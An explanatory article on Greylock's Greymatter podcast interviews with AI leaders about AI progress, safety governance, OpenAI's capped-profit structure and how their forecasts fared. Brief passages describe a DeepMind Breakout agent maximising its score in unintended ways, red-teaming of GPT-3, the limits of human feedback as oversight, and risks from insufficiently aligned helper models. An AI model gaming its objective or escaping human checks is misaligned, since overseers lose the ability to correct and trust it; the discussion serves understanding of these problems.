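# Greylock's Greymatter podcast and AI events: what AI leaders said there about progress, safety and regulation

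## The podcast, its hosts and the first interviews on general AI in 2019

Greymatter is the podcast of Greylock Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Most episodes are about building a company, with topics such as pricing, security software and hiring. From 2019 on, Greylock's partners also interviewed people building artificial intelligence, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The episodes record what they said about the progress and dangers of AI, in several cases years before ChatGPT was released.

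Greylock's partners take turns hosting *Greymatter*. Jerry Chen covers cloud computing, for example, and Asheem Chandna covers data security. In some episodes, a partner reads an essay aloud. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman conducted most of the big AI interviews, and his fellow partner Saam Motamedi conducted some. Greylock advertises the podcast as "practical insights mixed with the bold optimism that defines entrepreneurship", and its hosts are unlikely to cross-examine their guests.

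Some of Greymatter's AI episodes are studio conversations made for the podcast, often tied to an announcement by Greylock or a company it backs. Others are recordings from Iconversations, an online speaker series that Hoffman hosts, or from The Intelligent Future, a one-day summit that Greylock held in August 2022 with Altman, Li, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and startup founders. Greylock released the summit talks as episodes from September. An episode's release date can therefore be months after the conversation took place. Greylock released Altman's summit interview again in February 2023, with a description that mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet launched when he spoke.

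### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises faces. Speakers define it differently. Greylock's 2019 episode descriptions refer to autonomous systems with human-level intelligence. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine might meet this economic definition and still lack abilities that most people would count as part of human intelligence.

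Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers, its users or humanity want, though these three may well disagree. Suleyman gave an example that helps explain the problem, though he used it for another purpose, in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a studio episode from early 2022. DeepMind trained a program to play the video game Breakout, giving it only the pixels on the screen and the score. The program learned that the best strategy was to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. In this case, the designers wanted a high score. The alignment problem arises when a high score no longer matches what the designers intended and the program keeps maximizing it.

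A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. It learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Most such models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Suleyman explained its central technique, "attention", using a sentence about the 44th president of the United States. In his example, the model weights each word by its relevance to the others, so it connects "Barack Obama" with "44th", "president" and the country.

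A foundation model is a large general model that serves as the base for many products. Suleyman said the name comes from one architecture's ability to handle text, images and sound. Such models appeal to investors because a startup can build on one without first training its own.

### Who was asking the questions

Hoffman was an insider at the companies he asked about. Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*, that he had invested in OpenAI and advised it since its founding in 2015. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) listed Hoffman among the directors of its nonprofit and his charitable foundation among its investors. So when his interviews with Brockman and Altman came out that spring, Hoffman sat on the board that controlled the company they ran. The money came from a charity, which weakens any suspicion that he favored OpenAI for personal gain,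 but not that he favored it out of loyalty.

Hoffman was also a Microsoft director. In July 2019, weeks after the two episodes, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), published in Fortune, describes the deal. Hoffman sat on the boards of both the investor and the recipient until March 2023. He is to leave Microsoft's board in December 2026, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*.

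In 2022, Hoffman and Suleyman, who had just joined Greylock as a venture partner, founded the AI company Inflection, which Greylock incubated. The firm also backed Adept, a startup building AI agents that operate office software. At the start of Greylock's *The Intelligent Future*, the episode that introduced the summit, the presenter Chris Yeh, who had written a book with Hoffman, disclosed that Inflection and Adept were among the firm's companies.

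Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because companies in Greylock's portfolio were paying for OpenAI's tools. But people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Altman had insisted he leave because of Inflection, and that Hoffman resented it (*Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, 2023).

Specialists in corporate governance disagree about how much such overlaps matter. "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit," Charles Elson of the University of Delaware told Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, answered that companies often invite such directors because they know the field deeply. A similar tradeoff applies to the interviews. Hoffman could get Altman to talk and knew enough to ask about the substance, but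 he was badly placed to ask whether OpenAI's board was doing its job.

An interview between partners is good evidence of what a guest was willing to say in public on a given date, and of the reasons the guest thought would persuade people. Anyone can later check a forecast against events, whatever shares the speaker holds. But when a founder tells an investor on the company's board that the company puts safety first, listeners learn the company's stated position and nothing about its practice. The guest list also can't serve as a survey of expert opinion, because Greylock chose people it funded, hired or hoped to do business with, along with a few it admired.

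### Brockman and Altman in 2019

Hoffman interviewed Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, at the 2019 conference of Startup Grind, an association of startup founders. Greymatter released the 31-minute recording on 30 May as *Can The Current AI Boom Scale To AGI?* (2019), and Greylock published edited excerpts with it. The excerpts contain only Brockman's answers, so they don't show how hard Hoffman pressed him. The accompanying post calls Hoffman an OpenAI investor, but its long list of his board seats, which includes Microsoft's, omits OpenAI's.

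Brockman began his answer to the question in the title by noting that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was some 60 years old but had only really begun to work in the previous seven. He credited the change to a greater supply of computing power and data, and to an algorithm that could use ever more of both. In one domain after another, he said, OpenAI had found that a larger network with suitable data and a well-tuned design "will work better". He conceded that a large gap remained, since babies draw meaning from experience and apply it to new problems, and the AI systems of 2019 did not. But he saw "signs of life", and thought the old dismissal of deep learning as mere pattern recognition was no longer quite true.

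This argument extrapolates from a trend. It includes no explanation of why scale should help or where the benefit might end, and a system can be better while still being far from general. The bet on scale turned out very well. By 2022 Suleyman, who had spent a decade at a rival laboratory, was describing OpenAI's scaling-up of the transformer as the advance that "took my breath away". Motamedi recalled that many of the experts Greylock consulted several years earlier had been sceptical, and that everyone had since changed their minds. Both men had a stake in the idea by then, but anybody could try the models.

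Brockman's remarks on governments have held up less well. He said nations and companies would compete but could all cooperate on safety, because it is hard to object to. He feared an arms race in the last stages before AGI, in which developers would move as fast as they could and the "first thing that's going to be removed is safety". He proposed building trust between countries early, before everyone could feel the stakes, while staying realistic about the chance of failure.

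The weak point is getting from agreement to restraint. Two laboratories can both want safe systems and still race if each believes the other will not slow down. The excerpts include no mechanism for each to verify the other's restraint, and no mention of a government that had accepted the offer.

He also said that stopping AI progress was neither possible nor desirable, given the benefits, but that nobody should "just go and deploy and see what happens later". He argued that building systems early would show their implications before they were released, and so leave the world a choice. This argument holds only if the builders can foresee from the laboratory how people will use a system, and can hold it back if they dislike what they see. Whether they can hold it back depends heavily on who funded the work and what those funders are owed.

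The interview with Altman, also 31 minutes long, followed on 6 June as Greymatter's *Safely Scaling Artificial General Intelligence with Reid Hoffman & Sam Altman* (2019). No Greylock transcript has turned up, so the only safe guide to its content is the firm's own description, which does not quote Altman. According to the description, AI would transform numerous industries over several decades, the arrival of AGI was hard to predict, and it was important to establish organisations early that could prioritise a good outcome for humanity. Hoffman is identified there as both an investor and a board member. Greylock's preview a week earlier had promised a discussion of OpenAI's technology and open-source projects. It is unclear from the description whether Altman and Hoffman discussed OpenAI's new legal structure, which was then three months old.

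### The capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. On 11 March 2019 it said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise that much and still protect its mission. So it set up OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company.

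Each investor agreed in advance to cap their return at a multiple of the sum invested, which was 100 for the first round. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake yielded $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, an OpenAI co-founder compared the equity to a bond, which is gone once the company has paid it off.

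OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps on their returns. It never disclosed Microsoft's cap, but *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post collecting public statements on the subject, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in under four years, and an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year may never reach it.

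OpenAI argued that limiting what it owed investors would make AI safer because the company could then give up profit. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the Charter came before their financial stake, with the warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also said it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got nothing, to avoid a race that left no time for safety, the danger Brockman had described at Startup Grind.

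The cap itself did little to protect safety. Below it, an investor gains from every extra dollar of profit, as in an ordinary company, and a cap of 100 times the investment is far above what nearly all investments return. The cap determined who would own the proceeds if AGI produced wealth on an unprecedented scale. The protection for safety came from the nonprofit's control and the voting rules. Some doubted even those. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn in 2019 that the whole organisation was a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

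By 2025 OpenAI wanted to drop its capped-profit structure. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. In April, in the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), former employees, legal scholars and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They pointed out that two years earlier Altman had told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped investors' profits, and had presented the caps as one of the safeguards that kept the company to its mission. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the caps. In a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman explained that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many strong AI companies.

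This argument has some merit. When many firms compete, no single one is likely to make the enormous profits that OpenAI designed its cap to limit, and a firm that caps its investors' returns will struggle to raise money against firms that don't. But such competition is also the race that Brockman had feared, and a company in a race has a greater need to be free to disappoint its investors.

The business became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. All its owners now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen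 more than tenfold after 15 years. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received all the money above the caps. It now has a claim to roughly a quarter of the company's entire value, which leaves it better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably much worse off in the extreme case the caps were designed for.

The safety provisions fared better, largely because Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made them a condition of not objecting to the recapitalization. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation also appoints and removes the company's directors.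 But at the time of the change, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised only that one more would leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

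## Interviews on safety and governance, 2021 to 2022: Li, Suleyman, Manyika and Murati

In 2019 OpenAI addressed safety largely through a legal structure. The guests Hoffman interviewed over the next few years focused on other approaches and concerns. Fei-Fei Li wanted researchers to think about ethics before they got their grants, and Mustafa Suleyman wanted companies to try new kinds of oversight. James Manyika of Google worried about biased data and public trust. Mira Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued that developers learn what is dangerous about a model by releasing it carefully.

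### Li and the Ethics and Society Review

Li is a computer scientist who co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2019 and co-directs it. She spent a sabbatical as chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Hoffman interviewed her in July 2021 for Greylock's Iconversation *Human-Centered AI*, and again with Murati at the August 2022 summit. He mentioned in the first interview that he chaired HAI's advisory board.

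At Greylock's summit, Li compared safety to health: "everybody wants it, but it's really hard to define it." She divided the making of an AI system into stages and asked what could go wrong at each. The first stage is choosing the problem, such as whether to replace workers or help them. The later stages are the data, the algorithm and the decisions people make with the results. In 2021 she gave the example of American medical AI, which drew most of its research data from California, Massachusetts and New York. A hiring program trained on past applicants for computing jobs would have few women in its data. Li said engineers could not just blame the data, because they could change the algorithm's objective.

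This is a good checklist for foreseeable harms, but it helps less with the danger Brockman had in mind, a very capable system built in a hurry. Li held that machines have no values of their own and only reflect human ones. But a program can also pursue its given goal in ways nobody chose, as DeepMind's Breakout player did when it tunnelled behind the wall.

Li's main practical example was Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). American universities already have ethics boards, but these protect participants in experiments. Under federal rules, they are not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the findings. An AI project without human subjects may therefore get no ethics review, even if it would make surveillance easier. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described in *ESR* how they designed the review and ran it for a year.

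Applicants for HAI grants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explaining which design decisions will reduce them. The organisers added the part about design because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. HAI first judges all the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which applicants must respond. HAI makes the final decision but releases no money until the process is over.

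In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the reviewers raised risks that the applicants had missed.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey afterwards. All said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The 58% figure is quite uncertain because so few people answered. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) gave a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% in *Ethics and Society Review*, the journal version of their paper. The effect so far seemed smaller in interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed and six more expected the review to shape their work later. One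 engineering team said it might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Bernstein and colleagues also warned that they had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied for the grant because of the review.

Li told Hoffman that engineers and scientists had asked for more of the ESR. This was true, but they mostly wanted better guidance, such as examples and specific questions. One medical researcher complained that the process did not help in deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

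A review panel that approves every project may be good at improving them, or too easy to satisfy. One team proposed a device to detect stress at work and recognised that oppressive employers could use it to monitor staff. The panel eventually accepted a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That promise has some value, but it does not bind a company that copies the device without those features.

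Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much academic research, that the ESR had by then covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, the review seems to have worked as Li hoped. Researchers who wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realised while writing their statement that the same tool could help someone design a poison. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR for more help.

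Hoffman and Li also argued that ethics need not slow innovation. Li's laboratory was using cameras to warn of falls among elderly people, and to address the privacy problem her students turned to differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. The existing algorithms were too slow for video, so the students worked on better ones and published papers about them. This work benefited a university laboratory, but a company with a product to launch might well have considered it a delay. At the summit, a former colleague of Li's from Google Cloud said that internal oversight boards there had slowed work somewhat. Li replied that society had to strike a balance, and told the story of the cameras.

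### The research cloud

The ESR has some power over researchers because they must complete it before HAI releases their funding, but it has none over companies, which build most of the leading systems. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models it tracked for 2025.

Li said in 2022 that computing power, data and talent were concentrating in a few companies, and she wanted the government to act. She said the country needed universities to keep up, partly to train more people. Her institute had led a campaign for a national research cloud, which would give academics access to computers and data they could not afford. Congress responded by creating a 12-member task force that included Li.

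The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). A pilot began in January 2024. It was due to expire two years later, but the government is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The National Science Foundation says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects.

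Funding has fallen far short of the plan. In September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre, with a budget of $35 million over five years according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The budget pays for coordination, a shared portal and training, while agencies, universities and companies provide the resources themselves. Bennet (2026) reported in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that a separate $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the resource in law.

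So Li got her research cloud, but it is too small to do much to loosen the companies' hold on the most advanced models. The pilot's partners have included Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Academics are better off with that help, but a public alternative that relies on donations from the leading companies is an odd check on their power.

### Suleyman and DeepMind's ethics board

Suleyman had turned to technology after losing faith in negotiation. He told Hoffman in Greylock's January 2022 interview that he had worked with academics and nonprofits at the 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen, and that the failure there showed him how hard it was to reach large international agreements. Meanwhile, Facebook had gained about 100 million users in a few years. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

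When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, the founders insisted that the deal include an internal AI ethics board. Suleyman recalled that Google had thought them "pretty nuts" for working on AGI and wanting a board to manage the long-term consequences of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. DeepMind also considered legal structures that would build more oversight into its AGI work.

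He said of the board, "I'm not sure that we can say it was definitely successful." The founders had made many mistakes in setting it up, he said, and the whole field had not come close to solving governance. He wanted "radical experimentation", with companies trying new forms of oversight and quickly telling everyone what had worked and what had gone wrong.

The proposal is sensible, but Suleyman had just passed up a chance to follow it. He did not say who had sat on the ethics board, what powers it had or whether it had ever changed a decision. Without those details, another founder could learn only that such boards are difficult. Hoffman had asked for the lessons, but after this answer he moved on to Suleyman's plans as an investor. Earlier in the interview he had been more willing to raise an awkward subject, asking about staff complaints over Suleyman's management style. Suleyman apologised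 and described in some detail how he was trying to change.

Suleyman wanted people to have real influence over how AI arrives in their lives, so that it "doesn't just happen to people". A good board inside Google might have restrained the company, but it would have given the public very little influence. For the public to have a say, somebody outside the company must be able to refuse, and that would mean returning to the slow politics that Suleyman had left behind in Copenhagen.

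### A sum that does not add up

Suleyman also said that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three months over the previous ten years, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's Law, the rule that chips double in capacity about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

These numbers cannot all be right. Growth of 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, or four and a half years at three months each. Ten years would allow 40 doublings, or growth of about a trillion-fold. The comparison is also inconsistent, because at one doubling every two years, sevenfold growth takes less than six years, and ten years would give 32-fold growth.

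Suleyman probably gave the right totals but the wrong period. The 300,000-fold figure comes from an analysis OpenAI published in 2018, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Eighteen doublings at that rate take just over five years.

The slip matters to anyone who uses the figures to look ahead, because an investor would plan very differently for each growth rate. If computing power really had grown 300,000-fold in ten years, it would have doubled about every six and a half months. At that rate, it would grow about 550-fold over the next five years, whereas doubling every three months would mean growth of about a million-fold. Suleyman was still right, on any reading of his numbers, that training was growing far faster than Moore's Law. But he was speaking to encourage founders and investors, and nobody in the conversation checked the arithmetic.

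### Manyika on AGI and bias

Manyika spent more than 27 years at the consultancy McKinsey before Google made him its first senior vice president of technology and society. Hoffman, an old friend, interviewed him for Iconversations soon after the appointment.

Manyika said that AI experts were split on AGI. About half of a room of them would say that existing methods were enough, and they tended to think AGI was close. The rest expected to need new ideas. Manyika agreed with the second group, saying "we need more conceptual breakthroughs before we get to AGI." He said that the systems of the time were weak at reasoning about causes, applying what they had learned from one task to another, and coming up with new conjectures in mathematics. He did not say what would count as a conceptual breakthrough, so his view is hard to test. If a much larger model gains one of these abilities, someone can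 always say that a breakthrough was hidden in the details of its training. Manyika also thought that society should prepare before the argument was settled.

He was more specific about bias, saying in the Greylock interview that the fault often lay in how society gathers data. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others and so record more crime there, and a program trained on those records will predict more crime in the same places. In lending, by contrast, people with little financial history leave few records, so an algorithm judges them badly.

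This is true, but it can sound like an excuse for the people who build the algorithms. Manyika himself gave the counterargument that a biased judge affects the cases in one courtroom, while a biased program can affect every court that uses it. He also mentioned a paper that had found 21 definitions of fairness. More data won't settle which to use because, as Bernstein and colleagues note, a system generally can't satisfy the competing definitions all at once. Somebody has to choose, and the people affected may disagree with the choice.

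Manyika said the leading AI researchers were "the good folks, so far", but that this might not always be so and the world might need clearer rules. He said the public would trust the researchers more if it could hear their debates. He also identified a problem that Brockman had not addressed in 2019. Governments led the development of nuclear technology and can detect its use, but companies lead the development of AI and its use is much harder to detect, so any agreement to slow down would be harder to enforce.

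### Murati on learning by release

Manyika described another disagreement, over when to release AI systems. Some developers want to release them and correct the errors that real users find, while others want to "test and test and test" first. At the August 2022 summit, Murati argued for cautious release. Hoffman was then on OpenAI's board, so he was in effect asking one of the company's senior executives to explain its policy.

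Her main example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had offered through an API. An API lets outside developers use a model while it stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can monitor their use and cut them off. OpenAI began with a small group of users and allowed only uses it thought it could control, such as search and sorting text into categories, but not yet open-ended writing. Outside experts "red-teamed" the model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI then widened access as it learned more about the risks, an approach called iterative deployment.

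Murati's reason was that OpenAI's own predictions had been wrong. The company had been convinced that misinformation would be GPT-3's most important risk, but spam was a much bigger problem in practice. She said something similar had happened with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, but did not explain what.

In 2019 Brockman had argued that building systems early would show their implications before release. Three years later Murati said that the laboratory had repeatedly been wrong about which danger to expect, which counts against his argument. If she was right, developers cannot find out what their models do without real users, and the public bears some of the risk in the meantime.

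The spam example supports her, but less strongly than it seems to. An API's owner can easily notice spam because one customer produces many similar messages. Misinformation is harder to spot because a false article may look like any other, and the harm happens later, when people believe it. The difference between the two risks may therefore partly reflect what OpenAI could detect.

Releasing GPT-3 also gave OpenAI customer feedback it could use to improve the model, which made things up and did not indicate when it lacked an answer. OpenAI used this feedback together with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same request and pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the training of the language model. This produced InstructGPT, a series of models that followed instructions more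 reliably. Murati said customers preferred them to the original, and OpenAI made them the default in its API.

Murati concluded optimistically that because the safer model was also more useful, other companies would have to match it, and safety would become part of ordinary competition. This works for faults that annoy customers, such as invented answers. But she also described InstructGPT as doing what "the operator actually wants", which is no safeguard when the operator is a spammer. Where the customer and the public want different things, competition may well favour what the customer wants.

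RLHF is also limited because it depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. At the time, OpenAI had a person check the model's output in sensitive uses. Murati warned that this would not scale to more powerful models, and that people would need new techniques to help them judge the results. One such technique, which Manyika had mentioned, is to have other language models check the output. That saves human effort, but somebody still has to know whether the checking models are reliable.

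The best challenge came from an audience member, who pointed out that some effects appear only when a technology is widely used, and asked how OpenAI thought about those. Murati said developers were "just scratching the surface", and that the world needed to think about governing AI as it does electricity. She offered no method for dealing with the effects themselves. A gradual release can catch a problem that shows up among the first thousand users, but a small trial will miss harm that comes from millions of people relying on the same system. By the time that harm appears, the product may be difficult to withdraw.

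Learning by release also relies on a model being fairly harmless before release. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-3, which could only produce text, but it is a poor one for an AI agent that can run programs and reach the internet, because the agent could damage other people's systems during a test. Its developer would need to foresee the danger in the laboratory, and by Murati's account OpenAI had several times guessed wrong at that stage.

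## Forecasts made at the August 2022 summit, and how they have fared

Greylock held The Intelligent Future three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hoffman's interview with Altman there contains the boldest forecasts in the series, but they are hard to score because Altman gave few dates. Altman also knew more than his audience did, as OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its next large language model, in the month of the summit. Hoffman, an OpenAI director, was in a position to know this too, but in the first episode of the series he said only that a GPT-4 was coming.

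### Search, chatbots and agents

Hoffman first asked what businesses people could build on large language models. In the transcript Hoffman published as *AI for the Next Era*, Altman replied that nobody had yet gone after Google, but that better language models would bring "a serious challenge to Google for the first time" within a few years. He added that Google might build the new kind of search itself.

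Both things happened. People began asking ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google, and OpenAI added web search to it in 2024. Google started placing AI-written answers above its links the same year. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolized search, declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with Google. But Google's search revenue still rose, from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, according to its parent company, Alphabet.

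Altman also told the audience of founders that chatbots, which Silicon Valley had tried and then mocked, had been "just too early" and could now work. ChatGPT proved this within three months, and its success surprised him. In January 2023 he told the journalist Connie Loizos that developers had had access to the underlying model for about ten months. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI kept urging them to build a chat product, and when nobody quite did, it built one itself.

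Agents that use computers took longer to arrive. Altman said people were already doing "amazing work" on them and expected very large businesses to follow. In Greylock's opening episode, Motamedi gave the example of a user who mentions that his mother's birthday is next Wednesday. The program suggests three presents, orders the one he picks and sends it with a card. Products like this reached a mass market only in 2026. By April of that year OpenAI was concentrating on AI that uses a person's computer, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can send email and buy things through the user's accounts. Founders who started an agent company in 2022 because of such forecasts were right about the product, but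 they needed enough money to last four years.

### Adept and the "middle layer"

Altman expected a handful of companies to train the large base models. Startups would adapt these models for uses such as medicine, and each would improve its version with data from its own users. He thought this "middle layer" would create a lot of lasting value. He was "skeptical of all of the startups" trying to train their own models, and said, "I don't think that's going to keep going."

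Hoffman had backed two such startups, Inflection and Adept. In the printed transcript, he doesn't defend them and next asks about surprises. Altman also had an interest, since a startup that took his advice would probably become OpenAI's customer instead of its competitor.

Adept's fate supports Altman's forecast. David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google, co-founded the company in 2022, and it raised about $415 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan, his remaining co-founders and part of the staff, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that if it had kept training its own base models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money. Inflection had made a similar arrangement with Microsoft that March.

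But other young companies did what Altman doubted they could. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was already a startup training its own models when he spoke. In November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, released a model in January 2025 that came close to the leading American models.

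Altman was right that the cost of computing was the obstacle, but wrong that it would stop every startup. Anthropic overcame it by raising $8 billion from Amazon alone by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek had a rich parent company. Adept raised $415 million, a huge sum for an ordinary software company, but that was not enough.

The middle layer has produced some large businesses. Investors valued Anysphere at $29 billion in November 2025. It built its programming tool, Cursor, on other companies' models, but has begun training models too. Its suppliers OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their own programming tools. ChatGPT also put OpenAI in competition with companies that had built products on its models.

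Kevin Scott of Microsoft gave slightly different advice at the summit. According to Greylock's transcript, he said founders should first try to get what they need from a large general model, by writing better instructions or tuning it on their own data. They could then switch to a stronger model when one arrived. He made an exception for tasks outside the general models' scope, such as simulating how atoms interact. Scott's advice weakens Altman's case for the middle layer. If a new general model beats last year's tuned one, the startup's tuned model was only a temporary advantage, and its lasting assets are its customers and its data.

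### New scientific knowledge

Altman thought the experts' biggest mistake was to believe that language models would only repeat what people already knew. He expected them to generate "net new knowledge for humanity". In 2022, specialised programs were already contributing to science, notably DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and tools such as the programming assistant Copilot made scientists faster. Altman went further and predicted that general models would make discoveries themselves.

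He was right about mathematics. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

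The results include a proof by OpenAI's model of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the hardest questions in the theory of computing. The conjecture implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that a specialist who had spent years on the conjecture found a completely new construction in the proof. This answers the objection Altman had in mind, that a language model can only recombine what others have done. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

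Altman's other example was curing cancer, which AI has not done. His optimism about biology may still prove justified, but success in mathematics is weak evidence for it, because a computer can check a proof within hours, while a drug has to go through years of trials in patients.

### A co-worker of median ability

Greylock's printed transcript ends with the discussion of science. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* and Glasp's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), two automatic summaries of the recording, give the same outline of what followed, and Altman repeated much of it elsewhere.

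Altman defined AGI as a system equal to a median human whom a company could hire as a remote co-worker. The important skill, he said, was learning to do whatever the job required. He used nearly the same words in a 2023 magazine profile, which International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes. The commentator Daniel Miessler's *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* objects that a person of median intelligence would struggle as a programmer or lawyer, so Altman must have meant somebody well above the median.

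One strength of the definition is that an employer could test it. By the end of 2025 Altman was comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a co-worker who could take on an hour's work, according to TeamDay's *Sam Altman*. On OpenAI's own test, which covers tasks from more than 40 occupations, a version of the model matched or beat human experts about 74% of the time. But those tasks were defined in advance, and a median employee also has to remember last month's decisions and notice when the instructions make no sense.

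Altman has become less exact about AGI. He has called it a fuzzy concept with several definitions, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports, and has suggested that it may already have passed. He also seems to have lowered his bar for superintelligence. At the summit he reserved the word for a system more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he said that scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence. Some of the mathematics of 2026 arguably meets the later standard, but nothing yet meets the earlier one.

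### AI that helps with alignment

Altman told the summit that AI could help solve the alignment problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published on 24 August, set this out as company policy, with the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". The plan is circular, because people would have to trust the first system before they knew how to make such systems trustworthy. OpenAI acknowledged that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned (quoted by the blogger dmm, 2022).

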